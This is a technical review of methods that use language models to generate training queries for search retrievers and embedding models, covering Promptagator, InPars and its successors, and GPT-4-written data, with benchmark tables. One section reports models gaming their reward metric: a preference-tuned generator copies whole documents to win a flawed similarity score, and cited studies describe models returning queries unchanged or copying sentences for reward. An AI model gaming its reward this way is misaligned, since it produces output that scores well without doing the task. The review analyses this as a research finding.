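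Errors that follow a pattern get through round-trip filtering, which tests whether a query retrieves its document, not whether the document satisfies the search intent. With the zero-shot prompt, FLAN sometimes copied a sentence from the document, and a copied sentence easily retrieves its source. The paragraph on skin whitening would probably pass for the same reason, although it argues for the wrong side.

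The filter also discards valid queries that several documents answer. For example, five leaflets may all explain whether one can drink alcohol while taking ibuprofen. If FLAN writes that question for one leaflet and the retriever ranks another first, the filter removes the question from the training data. Most of the discarded pairs that Dai and colleagues examined had queries that were too general or unrelated to the document, but some were good pairs whose document had ranked below others. They suggest choosing K separately for each query. With K = 1, the remaining queries are likely to be more specific than the ones people type, so the filter can reduce label noise while adding to the distribution mismatch.

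Another solution is to keep the query and change its document. In *Gecko*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2024) had a language model rank the passages retrieved for each generated query and used the top one as the positive passage. In about 15% of cases, the top passage was not the one the query came from. They noticed that generated queries often concern just one aspect of a long passage, and another passage may cover that aspect better.

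Other developers kept the round trip but changed the model that performs it. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) describes a two-stage filter in which the retriever must rank the source passage in its top 20 and a reranker must then rank it first. *DMRetriever* (2025), which presents a family of retrievers for disaster management, requires agreement between models because its developers considered existing open models too weak in that field to filter on their own. In *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini model both wrote the queries and removed poor ones, such as those nobody would realistically search.

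### Results

Dai and colleagues evaluated the method on 11 BEIR datasets. They left out Natural Questions and Quora because FLAN's training had included data from both. The main competitor was ColBERT v2, a retriever trained on MS MARCO that compares queries and documents token by token, which is more accurate than comparing two vectors but costs more to run. All scores are nDCG@10, times 100:

| | ArguAna | Touché-2020 | FiQA | HotpotQA | DBPedia | SciFact | Average of all 11 |
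|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.5 | 36.7 | 23.6 | 60.3 | 31.3 | 66.5 | 41.8 |
| ColBERT v2 | 46.3 | 26.3 | 35.6 | 66.7 | 44.6 | 69.3 | 46.2 |
| Promptagator, zero-shot | 53.8 | 26.6 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 62.3 | 45.5 |
| Promptagator, few-shot | 59.4 | 34.5 | 46.2 | 61.4 | 38.0 | 65.0 | 47.8 |
| Few-shot, with reranker | 63.0 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 73.6 | 43.4 | 73.1 | 52.8 |

In the full results of *Promptagator*, the few-shot retriever beat ColBERT v2 by 1.6 points and SPLADE v2, another strong retriever trained on MS MARCO, by 1.2. The abstract gives the lead over ColBERT v2 as "more than 1.2" points. Adding the reranker raised the average by a further 5 points to 52.8, compared with 51.1 for a 3-billion-parameter monoT5 reranker trained on MS MARCO.

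The few-shot retriever's lead over ColBERT v2 comes from three datasets: it was ahead by 13.1 points on ArguAna, 10.6 on FiQA (financial questions) and 8.2 on Touché-2020. On the other eight, ColBERT v2 was ahead by an average of 1.8 points. This roughly fits the idea that task-specific queries help more when the task is less like MS MARCO. FiQA fits less well because, like MS MARCO, it is a question-answering task. On Touché-2020, the retriever without the reranker was still worse than BM25.

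Adding examples to the prompt raised the average score by 2.3 points over the zero-shot version. On ArguAna, the examples added 5.6 points, but the zero-shot retriever was already 7.5 points ahead of ColBERT v2, with generated queries that were mostly short questions. More than half of the few-shot retriever's lead over ColBERT v2 on this dataset therefore did not depend on showing FLAN what a counterargument is. The rest may come from the intent shown in the examples or from the longer queries, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

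Bad examples in a few-shot prompt can be worse than no examples. On Climate-FEVER, a dataset of claims about the climate, the score fell from 21.4 without examples to 16.8 with them. The dataset's annotators had marked each document as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information, and BEIR counts all three as relevant. Some examples in the prompt may therefore have paired a query with a document that had little to do with it. The score was 24.0 when the examples came from FEVER instead.

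Even good examples may not make the intent clear enough. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, had a language model infer from a few example pairs what counts as relevant and write it as instructions. The model then produced trial data, compared it with the examples and revised the instructions. For FiQA, the first instructions led to queries that summarised the document rather than questions an investor might ask. The model also rejected an example pair that matched a question about whether paying extra on a mortgage allows someone to postpone later payments with a document explaining that it does not. It did so because it had treated only documents that help carry out the plan as relevant.

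Revising the instructions raised the retriever's score by 23% on FiQA and 45% on NFCorpus, a set of medical and nutrition queries. Before the revision, the retrievers for both tasks were worse than one trained on MS MARCO. Lyu and colleagues also had people revise the instructions for six tasks. The automatically revised instructions led to better retrievers on four of them, but the human-revised ones were better for finding mathematical theorems.

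Dai and colleagues tested whether FLAN's earlier training on Natural Questions and Quora had helped by training a version without the two datasets and repeating the experiment. The average score, with FEVER's examples used for Climate-FEVER, fell from 48.5 to 47.0, and the FiQA score fell by 3.2 points. On MS MARCO, which FLAN had not been trained on, eight examples gave about the same result as 50,000 human-labelled ones when the retriever was otherwise identical.

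### Filtering helped some datasets and hurt others

Round-trip filtering improved the retriever on 8 of the 11 datasets, by 2.5 points on average over all 11. Dai and colleagues show the differences only in a chart. Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025), in *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, used the chart to work out the unfiltered scores for seven datasets:

| | DBPedia | HotpotQA | SCIDOCS | ArguAna | FiQA | NFCorpus | SciFact | Average of 7 |
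|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 33.2 | 57.6 | 17.1 | 58.2 | 46.3 | 34.1 | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| With filtering | 38.0 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 59.4 | 46.2 | 33.4 | 65.0 | 46.0 |

The two large gains are on Wikipedia collections. Wikipedia has so many articles that a vague query fits many of them, so the unfiltered data probably contained more pairs that were useless for training the retriever.

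Results got worse on NFCorpus and SciFact, which had the fewest generated queries. Dai and colleagues suspect that the retriever overfitted when it continued training on the data left after filtering. The filter may also be less reliable on a small collection, because a retriever can memorise a larger share of the bad pairs and will then rank their documents first.

### Promptodile: the same method with small open models

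Google did not release the 137B version of FLAN, and Abonizio and colleagues point out that Promptagator has no public code. Gwon and colleagues therefore rebuilt the method with ten open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and called the result Promptodile. They sampled up to 100,000 documents from each of the seven collections and generated eight queries for each, with task-specific prompts and a temperature of 0.7. They left out round-trip filtering so that differences between the generators would show more clearly. These are the average scores by generator:

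| Family | Up to 4B parameters | 7B parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3B: 45.1 | 8B: 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B: 43.7 | 7B: 44.5, 14B: 44.8 |
| Phi-3 | mini: 45.0 | medium: 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 39.6, 4B: 44.7 | 12B: 43.7 |

Only the 1B model was clearly worse. The other nine averaged 43.7 to 46.2, close to the 44.7 that the original scored without filtering, and the best of them matched the original's 46.0 with filtering. From 3 billion parameters upwards, using a larger generator from the same family raised the score by at most 1.2 points, and with Gemma it lowered the score by a point.

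The differences on individual tasks were larger than the averages suggest. On ArguAna, scores ranged from 49.1 with the 3B Qwen model to 61.8 with the 4B Gemma model. On FiQA, the best of the ten scored 42.4, below the original's 46.3. On HotpotQA, all ten beat the original's unfiltered score of 57.6 using a tenth of the data.

These comparisons with the original are less certain than those among the ten generators, because Promptodile started from a different retriever. Gwon and colleagues replaced the T5-based model with Contriever, which had also learned from raw text without labelled queries. When they used E5, another retriever of similar size, instead of Contriever on four of the datasets, the average rose from 44.7 to 48.1 with the same generated queries. That increase is larger than the spread among the nine best generators. The results therefore do not show that a 3B model writes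 queries as good as FLAN's.

Gwon and colleagues also suggest that filtering may matter less as generators improve, but they did not test this by training a filtered version of Promptodile.

Generating data with such models is cheap. Generating the HotpotQA queries with the 3B Llama model took about nine hours on four GPUs. The same number of tokens from OpenAI would have cost 124 USD at the time.

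### More relevant queries, no better retrievers

Gwon and colleagues tested whether more relevant generated queries train better retrievers. They had a 70B Llama model rate the queries generated for ArguAna and NFCorpus from 0 to 3 for relevance to their documents. Overall, the ratings did not correlate with the retrievers' scores. At the standard temperature of 0.7, sets of queries with higher ratings tended to train worse retrievers (a correlation of −0.48 over 21 sets).

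Their first hypothesis is that a generator may write eight relevant but nearly identical queries for a document, which gives a high average rating but makes the retriever overfit, especially on collections as small as these two. The correlation was positive (0.37) with a higher temperature and other settings that make the text more varied. This offers some support for the hypothesis, although with 20 sets of queries it could be chance. However, more varied sampling tended to improve retrievers trained on Gemma's and Qwen's queries but worsen those trained on Llama's and Phi's. Controlled tests of query variety are better suited to testing the hypothesis.

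The second hypothesis is that the ratings are wrong. Because the generator writes each query from the document, even an irrelevant query tends to share many words with it, and a language model may mistake this overlap for relevance. That would explain why the ratings predict so little, but it would explain a negative correlation only if the overlap also harms training, for example by teaching the retriever to rely on shared words.

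Wrong ratings are especially likely on ArguAna because the rating scale comes from research on web search, where a relevant document is one that helps with the query. By that standard, the paragraph defending skin-whitening products would get a high rating for the document opposing a ban on them, even though the two are on the same side.

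## Later versions and repetitions of InPars

Bonifacio and colleagues needed a paid OpenAI generator and a 3-billion-parameter reranker to beat BM25 on all five of their test sets. Some of them, and other researchers, have since rerun InPars with open generators, smaller rerankers and different filters.

### InPars-v2: a filter trained on human labels

In *InPars-v2*, Jeronymo and colleagues replaced GPT-3 Curie with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They kept the GBQ prompt with its three MS MARCO examples and generated one query per document for up to 100,000 documents in each of the 18 BEIR datasets. They also replaced the likelihood filter with a monoT5-3B reranker already trained on MS MARCO's human labels. The reranker scored every generated query against its source document, and they used the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs as training data.

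The reranker they then trained on these pairs was another monoT5-3B that had already learned from MS MARCO. These are the average nDCG@10 scores over the 18 datasets:

| Ranking by | Average |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.424 |
| monoT5-3B, human labels only | 0.533 |
| The same, then queries from the original InPars method | 0.539 |
| The same, then queries from InPars-v2 | 0.545 |

Human labels account for 11 points of the improvement over BM25, and generated queries account for about one. The InPars-v2 queries raised the score on 13 datasets, with the largest gains on TREC-COVID (0.801 to 0.846) and Climate-FEVER (0.288 to 0.323). The reranker was already worse than BM25 on the two argument datasets, ArguAna and Touché-2020, and the generated queries made it slightly worse.

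Bonifacio and colleagues had called InPars unsupervised, which was nearly true because the only human labels were the three pairs in the prompt. InPars-v2 depends on half a million human labels, both for the filter and for the reranker's earlier training. It still needs no labels from the new collection, so it can adapt an existing search model to that collection. But Boytsov and colleagues point out that it doesn't help a company that has no such model and can't use MS MARCO under its licence.

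A filter trained on MS MARCO also applies MS MARCO's idea of relevance. Tamber, Sourabh and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation*, used RankT5-3B, a reranker trained on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, to reorder the results of a much smaller retriever. It improved the ranking on 8 of 12 test sets, but on ArguAna the score fell from 63.6 to 34.9. A model that ranks rebuttals this badly is a poor judge of generated counterarguments. (The retriever may have had an unfair advantage, because its developers may have trained it on data similar to BEIR's.)

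The filter in InPars-v2 is also the same kind of model as the reranker it selects data for, and both had the same earlier training. The pairs the filter scores highest are therefore ones the reranker already gets right, so the reranker probably has little left to learn from them. This could be one reason the gain was so small, although Jeronymo and colleagues did not test it.

### InPars-Light: a reranker a hundredth of the size

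Boytsov and colleagues generated queries with BLOOM, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used no human labels beyond the three in the prompt. Bonifacio and colleagues had published Curie's queries with the documents, so Boytsov and colleagues could train the same 335-million-parameter reranker on queries from different generators and compare the results. The original results did not depend on OpenAI's Curie, since BLOOM's queries led to scores 7.2% higher on average and GPT-J's to scores 5.2% higher. The difference was largest on Robust04, where the reranker scored 0.402 with Curie's queries, 0.472 with GPT-J's and 0.510 with BLOOM's.

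Shrinking the reranker was harder. The smallest one tested, MiniLM, has six layers and 30 million parameters, and it reorders 100 candidates instead of 1,000. It can process over 500 passages a second on a single consumer GPU, so a search takes about a fifth of a second. With the original training recipe, however, it roughly matched BM25 at best, so it needed two extra steps.

One was a further round of training on the queries that passed round-trip filtering. The reranker in this filter was DeBERTa, a 435-million-parameter model that Boytsov and colleagues had trained on the generated data. The other step, all-domain pre-training, replaced the original round of training with one on all the generated queries from all the collections, unfiltered. These are the nDCG@10 scores on two of the test sets, averaged over three training runs:

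| | Natural Questions | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.325 | 0.677 |
| 30M, original recipe | 0.219 | 0.636 |
| 30M, original recipe, then round-trip-filtered queries | 0.324 | 0.693 |
| 30M, all-domain pre-training, then round-trip-filtered queries | 0.375 | 0.769 |
| 435M, original recipe | 0.448 | 0.802 |
| 435M, original recipe, then round-trip-filtered queries | 0.462 | 0.818 |
| 435M, all-domain pre-training, then round-trip-filtered queries | 0.327 | 0.695 |

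With both filtering and pre-training, the 30M reranker beat BM25 by 7% to 30% on all five original test sets. The original study's 220M reranker had clearly beaten BM25 on only two. On those two, filtering brought the 30M model roughly level with BM25, and most of its lead came from pre-training on unfiltered queries from every collection.

The scores in the last row are low because training failed in one of the three runs. In the best run, pre-training made little difference to the 435M model, which suggests that a larger model needs less general training in matching queries with documents before it can learn from one collection's data.

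Human labels were still better where available. Averaged over the test sets, the 30M reranker scored 1.13 times as high as BM25 after training on generated data and 1.21 times as high after training on MS MARCO. Training on MS MARCO and then on the filtered queries raised the ratio to 1.24. For the 435M reranker, adding the filtered queries after MS MARCO lowered the ratio from 1.42 to 1.36.

### The InPars Toolkit and the size of chance differences

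The original training code ran only on TPUs, Google's specialised processors. Abonizio and colleagues released software that runs the whole pipeline on ordinary GPUs and accepts any generator from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. They also published the trained rerankers and the generated queries for all 18 datasets, which had taken more than 2,000 GPU hours to produce. They included Promptagator's task-specific prompts in the toolkit but left out its round-trip filter, which they considered to need too much computation for now.

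The GPU version was checked by training the InPars-v2 rerankers on both a TPU and a GPU with the same generated data. The average score was 0.545 on both, and the scores differed by less than 0.01 on 14 of the 18 datasets. But on HotpotQA the score was 0.791 on the TPU and 0.711 on the GPU, and the scores on BioASQ and ArguAna differed by more than 0.03. Differences this large between two methods on a single dataset may therefore be unrelated to the methods.

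This makes their comparison of the two filters hard to read. With Promptagator's prompts, they got these scores:

| | HotpotQA | DBPedia | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.606 | 0.490 | 0.307 |
| Reranker filter | 0.790 | 0.394 | 0.139 |

These gains and losses are large, but across all 11 datasets compared, the average score is 0.510 with the likelihood filter and 0.518 with the reranker filter. Abonizio and colleagues don't explain why one filter should work better on HotpotQA and the other on Climate-FEVER. Without repeated runs, these results are too weak a basis for choosing a filter.

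The task-specific prompts had a clearer effect on ArguAna, where they raised the score from 0.371 to 0.506 with the likelihood filter and from 0.369 to 0.529 with the reranker filter. This may partly be because InPars cuts off every generated query at 64 tokens, while the real queries in ArguAna are whole arguments averaging 246 tokens. In the other 17 datasets, the average is between 5 and 25.

### InPars+: rerunning the method on SciFact

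In *InPars+*, Krastev, Hamar and colleagues (2025) used the toolkit to repeat the experiments on SciFact, where the queries are scientific claims and the documents are abstracts. The published score was 0.774 with either filter. Running the whole pipeline with GPT-J, they got 0.758 with the likelihood filter and 0.752 with the reranker filter. With Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open generator, they got 0.759 with both. Training on the published queries instead of new ones brought the score to 0.770, so most of the small gap came from regenerating the queries.

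SciFact is a poor test of whether the method works, though. *InPars-v2* reports that monoT5-3B already scores 0.774 on it after training on MS MARCO alone, and the published experiment showed no benefit from generated queries on this dataset. The reruns therefore confirm that the software works and that its results are roughly stable, but they cannot show that generated queries help.

### Tuning the generator and changing the prompt

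Krastev and colleagues then tried to make the generator write better queries, so that fewer would have to be thrown away. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a method from machine translation that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse output. For each of 100,000 MS MARCO documents, they had three queries: one written by a person, one by Llama 8B and one by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that served as the teacher. An automatic quality score determined which query was the preferred one, q⁺, and which was the rejected one, q⁻. The training then minimised:

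loss = −log σ(β log π(q⁺|d) − β log π(q⁻|d)) − log π(q⁺|d)

Here π(q|d) is the probability the generator gives to query q for document d, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred query becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The last term also lowers the loss when the preferred query becomes more probable in absolute terms.

They also tested step-by-step prompts, which replaced the three fixed examples with instructions to act as a research assistant and reason about the document's content before writing a query. This took more computation, and the model tended to continue the document instead of writing a query, so they specified words that would stop generation.

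Each set of queries then served to train a monoT5 reranker, which reordered BM25's top 1,000 documents. The table gives nDCG@10 for each dataset and leaves out averages, because some of those printed in *InPars+* do not match the scores beside them:

| Generator and prompt | TREC-COVID | NFCorpus | ArguAna | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.595 | 0.322 | 0.397 | 0.679 |
| GPT-J 6B, standard | 0.824 | 0.373 | 0.105 | 0.770 |
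| Llama 8B, standard | 0.845 | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.759 |
| Llama 70B, standard | 0.708 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.754 |
| Llama 8B, step-by-step | 0.856 | 0.390 | 0.368 | 0.786 |
| Tuned 8B, standard | 0.778 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.746 |
| Tuned 8B, task-specific | 0.769 | 0.368 | 0.609 | 0.749 |
| Tuned 8B, step-by-step | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.417 | 0.761 |

The 70B generator did worse than the 8B one on all four datasets, but the difference was large only on TREC-COVID, at almost 14 points. That gap may not be typical even for TREC-COVID. When Krastev and colleagues trained a small MiniLM reranker on queries from the same two generators, it scored only about a point lower on that dataset with the 70B model's queries.

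Other experiments give little reason to use a larger generator. Gwon and colleagues found no clear benefit above 3 billion parameters. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) had language models write hard negatives and got better retrievers with a 14B model than with a 30B one. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that larger generators helped on two MS MARCO test sets but did not always improve results.

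On ArguAna, standard prompts produced rerankers far worse than BM25. With task-specific prompts and the tuned generator, the score rose to 0.609, close to the 0.630 Dai and colleagues reported for Promptagator. Most of that increase probably comes from the prompts, since tuning alone brought the score only to 0.253, while Abonizio and colleagues had reached 0.529 with task-specific prompts and an untuned GPT-J. Krastev and colleagues did not test task-specific prompts with the untuned Llama model on ArguAna, which would have shown how much the prompts contributed.

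*InPars+* reports an oddly low starting score on ArguAna. With GPT-J, the standard prompt and the reranker filter, it reports 0.105, while Abonizio and colleagues scored 0.369 to 0.407 with nominally the same method. *InPars+* does not explain the difference, so the size of its improvement on this dataset is less reliable than its final score.

Tuning with the standard prompt lowered every score except the one on ArguAna. Step-by-step prompts with the untuned model raised every score, though by only 1 to 3 points outside ArguAna.

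### Copying the document to get a high score

The quality score that guided the tuning had a flaw. It was the average of two measures of similarity between query and document:

s = 0.5 × s_enc + 0.5 × s_BM25

To compute s_enc, a model turns both texts into vectors and compares their directions, giving a score of 1 if the directions are identical. To compute s_BM25, the program converts the query's BM25 score for its document into a share between 0 and 1 by comparing it with scores across the whole collection.

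A short, sensible query might have an s_enc of 0.70 but an s_BM25 of only 0.02, because many other documents contain the same few words. Its score is then 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.36. If the "query" is the document itself, the two vectors are identical and no other document matches all the words nearly as well, so both parts are close to 1 and the total is also close to 1, which no real query can beat.

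The tuned generator sometimes repeated the whole document. Krastev and colleagues give an example for a SciFact abstract about myelodysplastic syndromes (MDS), a group of blood cancers, with scores out of 100. The human-written claim, "Toll-like receptor (TLR) signaling is involved in the pathogenesis of human MDS", scored 36.1. The tuned generator's output, which began with the abstract's opening words, scored 99.6. Outputs from the untuned 8B and 70B models scored 94.2 and 96.3. If this abstract had been among the training documents, the human claim would have been the rejected example.

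A reranker learns little from a query that copies its document, except that identical texts match. Such a pair would probably pass round-trip filtering, like the copied sentences in Promptagator's data, and also a likelihood filter, because the text is very predictable once the generator has begun copying. Krastev and colleagues set an upper limit on the quality score to keep copies out of the tuning data. This removes the most obvious copies, but below the limit, queries that reuse more of the document still tend to score higher. The toolkit's option to drop queries that contain copied text addresses the problem more directly.

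Models have learned to copy for similar reasons in other tasks. In *SAGE* (2025), a model meant to improve search queries earned high rewards by returning the original query unchanged, until the researchers added a fixed penalty for doing so. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a reward for answers whose sentences are supported by retrieved passages. Sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported more than three times as often as copied ones, so training with this reward led one model to copy sentences and almost stop writing its own.

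Preference tuning can work with a different score. In *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2025) used a generator to write five queries for each web page and a reranker to choose between them. Before tuning, 62% of 250,000 generated queries retrieved their source page among the top 100 results. Afterwards 92% did, and a retriever trained on the remaining queries scored 0.263 instead of 0.164 (MRR@100 on MS MARCO documents). The queries also became shorter. For example, a full question about adjusting the idle on a pickup truck became "Adjusting idle on 2003 Toyota Tacoma". The generator had already been trained to write queries, and both the preferred and the rejected examples came from it, so probably few of them were copied pages that the reranker could score highly.

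### What discarding 90% of the queries buys

Bonifacio and colleagues gained 4 points on MS MARCO from filtering, but their comparison changed the number of queries as well as their quality. Krastev and colleagues separated the two on TREC-COVID by always training monoT5 on 10,000 queries, which the reranker filter chose from a pool of 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000. Larger pools generally led to better rerankers, so selection helps, although the improvement was uneven, with an unexplained peak at 50,000.

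With the small MiniLM reranker and BM25's top 100 documents, the same filter had opposite effects on two datasets:

| Generator | TREC-COVID, unfiltered | TREC-COVID, filtered | SciFact, unfiltered | SciFact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.775 | 0.733 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| Llama 70B | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.700 | 0.745 |

Krastev and colleagues suspect that on TREC-COVID the reranker gained more from having more examples than from having better ones. This fits the results of Boytsov and colleagues, whose 30-million-parameter reranker improved when it trained on unfiltered queries first.

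The gain of up to 4.5 points on SciFact is harder to explain. SciFact has only about 5,000 documents, so with one query per document, a rule that keeps the best 10,000 queries discards nothing. Consistent with this, Abonizio and colleagues got identical scores from the two filters on SciFact with either set of prompts. If Krastev and colleagues used the 10,000-query rule on SciFact, their gain must come from chance differences in training. The rule also discards nothing on ArguAna and NFCorpus, which have fewer than 10,000 documents each.

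Discarding queries mainly wastes computing time. Generating 100,000 queries with GPT-J takes about 30 hours on one A100 GPU, and about 27 of those hours go to queries that the filter discards. Boytsov and colleagues put the cost of generating as many queries with BLOOM at under 10 USD per collection. With a large reranker and a large collection, a gain of a few nDCG points is worth that expense. With a small reranker, it is better to train on the 90,000 rejected queries first and then on the ones that passed the filter.

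## Retrieval examples written entirely by GPT-4

In InPars and Promptagator, the generator writes queries for existing documents. For *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo write the whole example: the search task, the query, a document that answers it and a hard negative.

They wanted a general-purpose model, whereas Promptagator trains a separate retriever for each collection. A text embedding model turns texts into vectors, as a dense retriever does, but besides search it is used to sort texts into categories, cluster them by topic and measure how similar two sentences are. Training such a model takes examples of many tasks, few of which come with a collection of documents to start from.

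### One prompt for tasks, another for examples

Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to suggest about 20 useful search tasks. Its suggestions included finding a company's financial reports from its stock ticker symbol and finding reviews of a book from its title. In a new session, they gave GPT-4 one of these tasks and asked for a query, a relevant document and a hard negative. For one task, GPT-4 wrote a query about using Microsoft Power BI for data analysis, a Power BI tutorial as the relevant document and an Excel tutorial as the hard negative. They also tried combining both steps in a single prompt, but the data were less varied.

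Before each call, a program fills in placeholders in the second prompt at random:

| Placeholder | Possible values |
|---|---|
| How common the query is | common, long-tail (rare), extremely long-tail |
| Query length | under 5 words, 5 to 15 words, at least 10 words |
| Clarity of the query | clear, understandable with some effort, ambiguous |
| Minimum document length | 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words |
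| Education needed to understand the texts | high school, college, PhD |
| Language | one of 93, with more weight on widely used ones |

Even without counting languages, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 = 486 combinations for each task. The sampling settings also favour variety. The temperature is 1.0, compared with 0.7 in Promptagator. Top-p, which excludes improbable tokens when set below 1, is also 1.0.

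The prompt forbids copying the query into the documents and requires the hard negative to contain some useful information, but less than the relevant document. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* extends this to four passages of graded relevance for each query. However, Sinha found that retrievers trained on generated hard negatives performed consistently worse than those trained on negatives from a real collection.

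Other versions of the prompt cover tasks besides ordinary search. The classification version uses the text to classify as the query, the correct label as the relevant document and a misleading label as the negative. Further versions produce pairs of short texts, pairs of long texts, translations and sentences with different degrees of similarity.

Wang and colleagues generated 500,000 examples with 150,000 different task descriptions, using about 180 million tokens, or 360 per example. A quarter of the examples came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not always follow the prompt. They discarded exact duplicates and output in the wrong format, but they do not describe checking whether each document answers its query.

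### Generated data alone, human labels alone and both

The task model was Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, so it is over 60 times the size of Promptagator's retriever. The one-sentence task description goes in front of each query. The documents stay as they are, so the same document vectors serve every task. Training minimises this loss for each query q and its relevant document d⁺:

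loss = −log [ e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / (e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q, n)/τ)) ]

cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The sum runs over the negatives n, and τ is a constant set to 0.02. Suppose the cosine is 0.80 for the relevant document and 0.75 for a single negative. Dividing the difference of 0.05 by τ gives 2.5, so the relevant document's term is e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 times the negative's. Its share of the total is 12.2/13.2 = 0.92, and the loss is 0.08. If the cosines were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

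Wang and colleagues tested the models on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 English datasets for embedding models. Its retrieval part consists of 15 BEIR datasets. These are the average scores, with the number of datasets in brackets:

| Training data | Retrieval (15) | Classification (12) | Clustering (11) | All (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO's human labels only | 54.4 | 71.6 | 47.1 | 62.7 |
| Generated data only | 46.9 | 78.2 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
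| Generated data and MS MARCO | 52.2 | 78.3 | 49.9 | 64.5 |
| Generated data and 13 public datasets | 56.9 | 78.5 | 50.3 | 66.6 |

Training on the generated data gave a slightly higher overall average (last column) than training on MS MARCO's human labels, but a retrieval score 7.5 points lower. MS MARCO is one of the 15 retrieval datasets, but this can't explain the gap, since even a 100-point lead on one dataset would raise the retrieval average by less than 7 points. Adding the generated data to MS MARCO also lowered the retrieval score, from 54.4 to 52.2, so someone who only needs a search engine would have done better with MS MARCO alone. The higher overall average comes mainly from classification and clustering, for which MS MARCO has no examples.

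The choice of base model mattered about as much as the half million generated examples. Starting from Llama 2 instead of Mistral lowered the overall average by 1.6 points, and leaving out the generated examples lowered it by 1.8.

Wang and colleagues requested examples in 93 languages, but the model was not strong in all of them. On MIRACL, a search benchmark with human judgements, the version trained on all the data averaged 62.9 over 16 languages, while mE5-large, an older multilingual model, averaged 66.5. In Hindi, it scored 52.1 and mE5-large scored 62.0. The researchers attribute the weaker results to Mistral's mostly English training text. The generated data also included only about 1,000 examples for each of the 75 least-represented languages.

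### What a real document contributes

Wang and colleagues did not release their generated data. Springer, Adlakha and colleagues rebuilt it in *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), using the same prompts and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Their published examples show some of the problems that can arise when a pair isn't based on a real document.

In one example, the 8B model wrote a 20-word query about particulate matter and heart disease in poor urban areas. The relevant document's conclusion repeats all 20 words in the same order, although the prompt forbids copying. A retriever learns little from such a pair, as with the copied text in *InPars+*.

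Another task was to find views disputing the psychological benefits of meditation. The 8B model's query praises meditation and ends by asking for opposing views, but the "relevant" document praises meditation too. FLAN made the same mistake with Promptagator's prompt for counterarguments. In that case, a search could have found a rebuttal in the real collection, but a fully generated example has no correct document unless the generator writes one.

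The generated examples may also contain invented facts. For a query about documentaries on microplastics, the 70B model described *The Devil We Know*, a film about a chemical used to make Teflon, as a film about the history of plastics. Such errors do little harm to an embedding model, which only has to learn that the description matches the query, but they would do more harm to a model that has to learn facts.

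When GPT-4 writes the documents as well as the queries, the documents no longer come from the collection that people will search. A hospital's files, for example, contain abbreviations, half-filled forms and scanning errors, and a retriever trained on them learns to handle these. GPT-4's documents are complete, tidy essays on topics that GPT-4 suggested. Both the queries and the documents can therefore differ from those in actual use, whereas with InPars a distribution mismatch could arise only from the queries or from the choice of documents.

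Round-trip filtering is also less informative when the documents are generated. A program could search them with each generated query and check whether the paired document ranks first, but ranking first is easy when the other documents are unrelated. In a real collection, the document would have to outrank hundreds of others on the same subject.

### Where the generated data help

Springer and colleagues generated nearly 500,000 examples with each Llama model and mixed them with about 1.5 million examples from public datasets. They also trained models on the public datasets alone, a comparison missing from the original study. These are the average MTEB scores:

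| Base model | Public data only | With data from Llama 8B | With data from Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 58.3 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The generated data helped every base model, and the weakest one gained the most. The strongest one's retrieval score barely changed, rising from 58.7 to 59.1 with the 8B model's data and falling to 58.2 with the 70B model's. The larger generator was again hardly worth its price, since its data cost five times as much and improved the average by at most half a point.

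To find out which examples were responsible, Springer and colleagues divided the generated data by the lengths of the two texts:

| Type | What it mostly trains |
|---|---|
| Short-long | Search: a query and a document |
| Long-short | Classification: a text and its label |
| Short-short | Matching of short texts, such as a word and its definition |
| Long-long | Matching of long texts, such as an argument and a counterargument |

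Each type can be in the training data or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They trained a model on each combination, always together with the public data. The influence of a type is then a difference between two averages:

influence = mean score of the 8 models with it − mean score of the 8 models without it

With Mistral version 0.2 as the base model and Llama 70B as the generator, long-short examples raised classification scores by 6.65 points and clustering scores by 1.19. Short-long examples raised reranking scores by 0.27 points but lowered sentence similarity scores by 1.34. Short-short examples did not significantly improve scores on any kind of task. Other combinations of base model and generator showed similar trade-offs.

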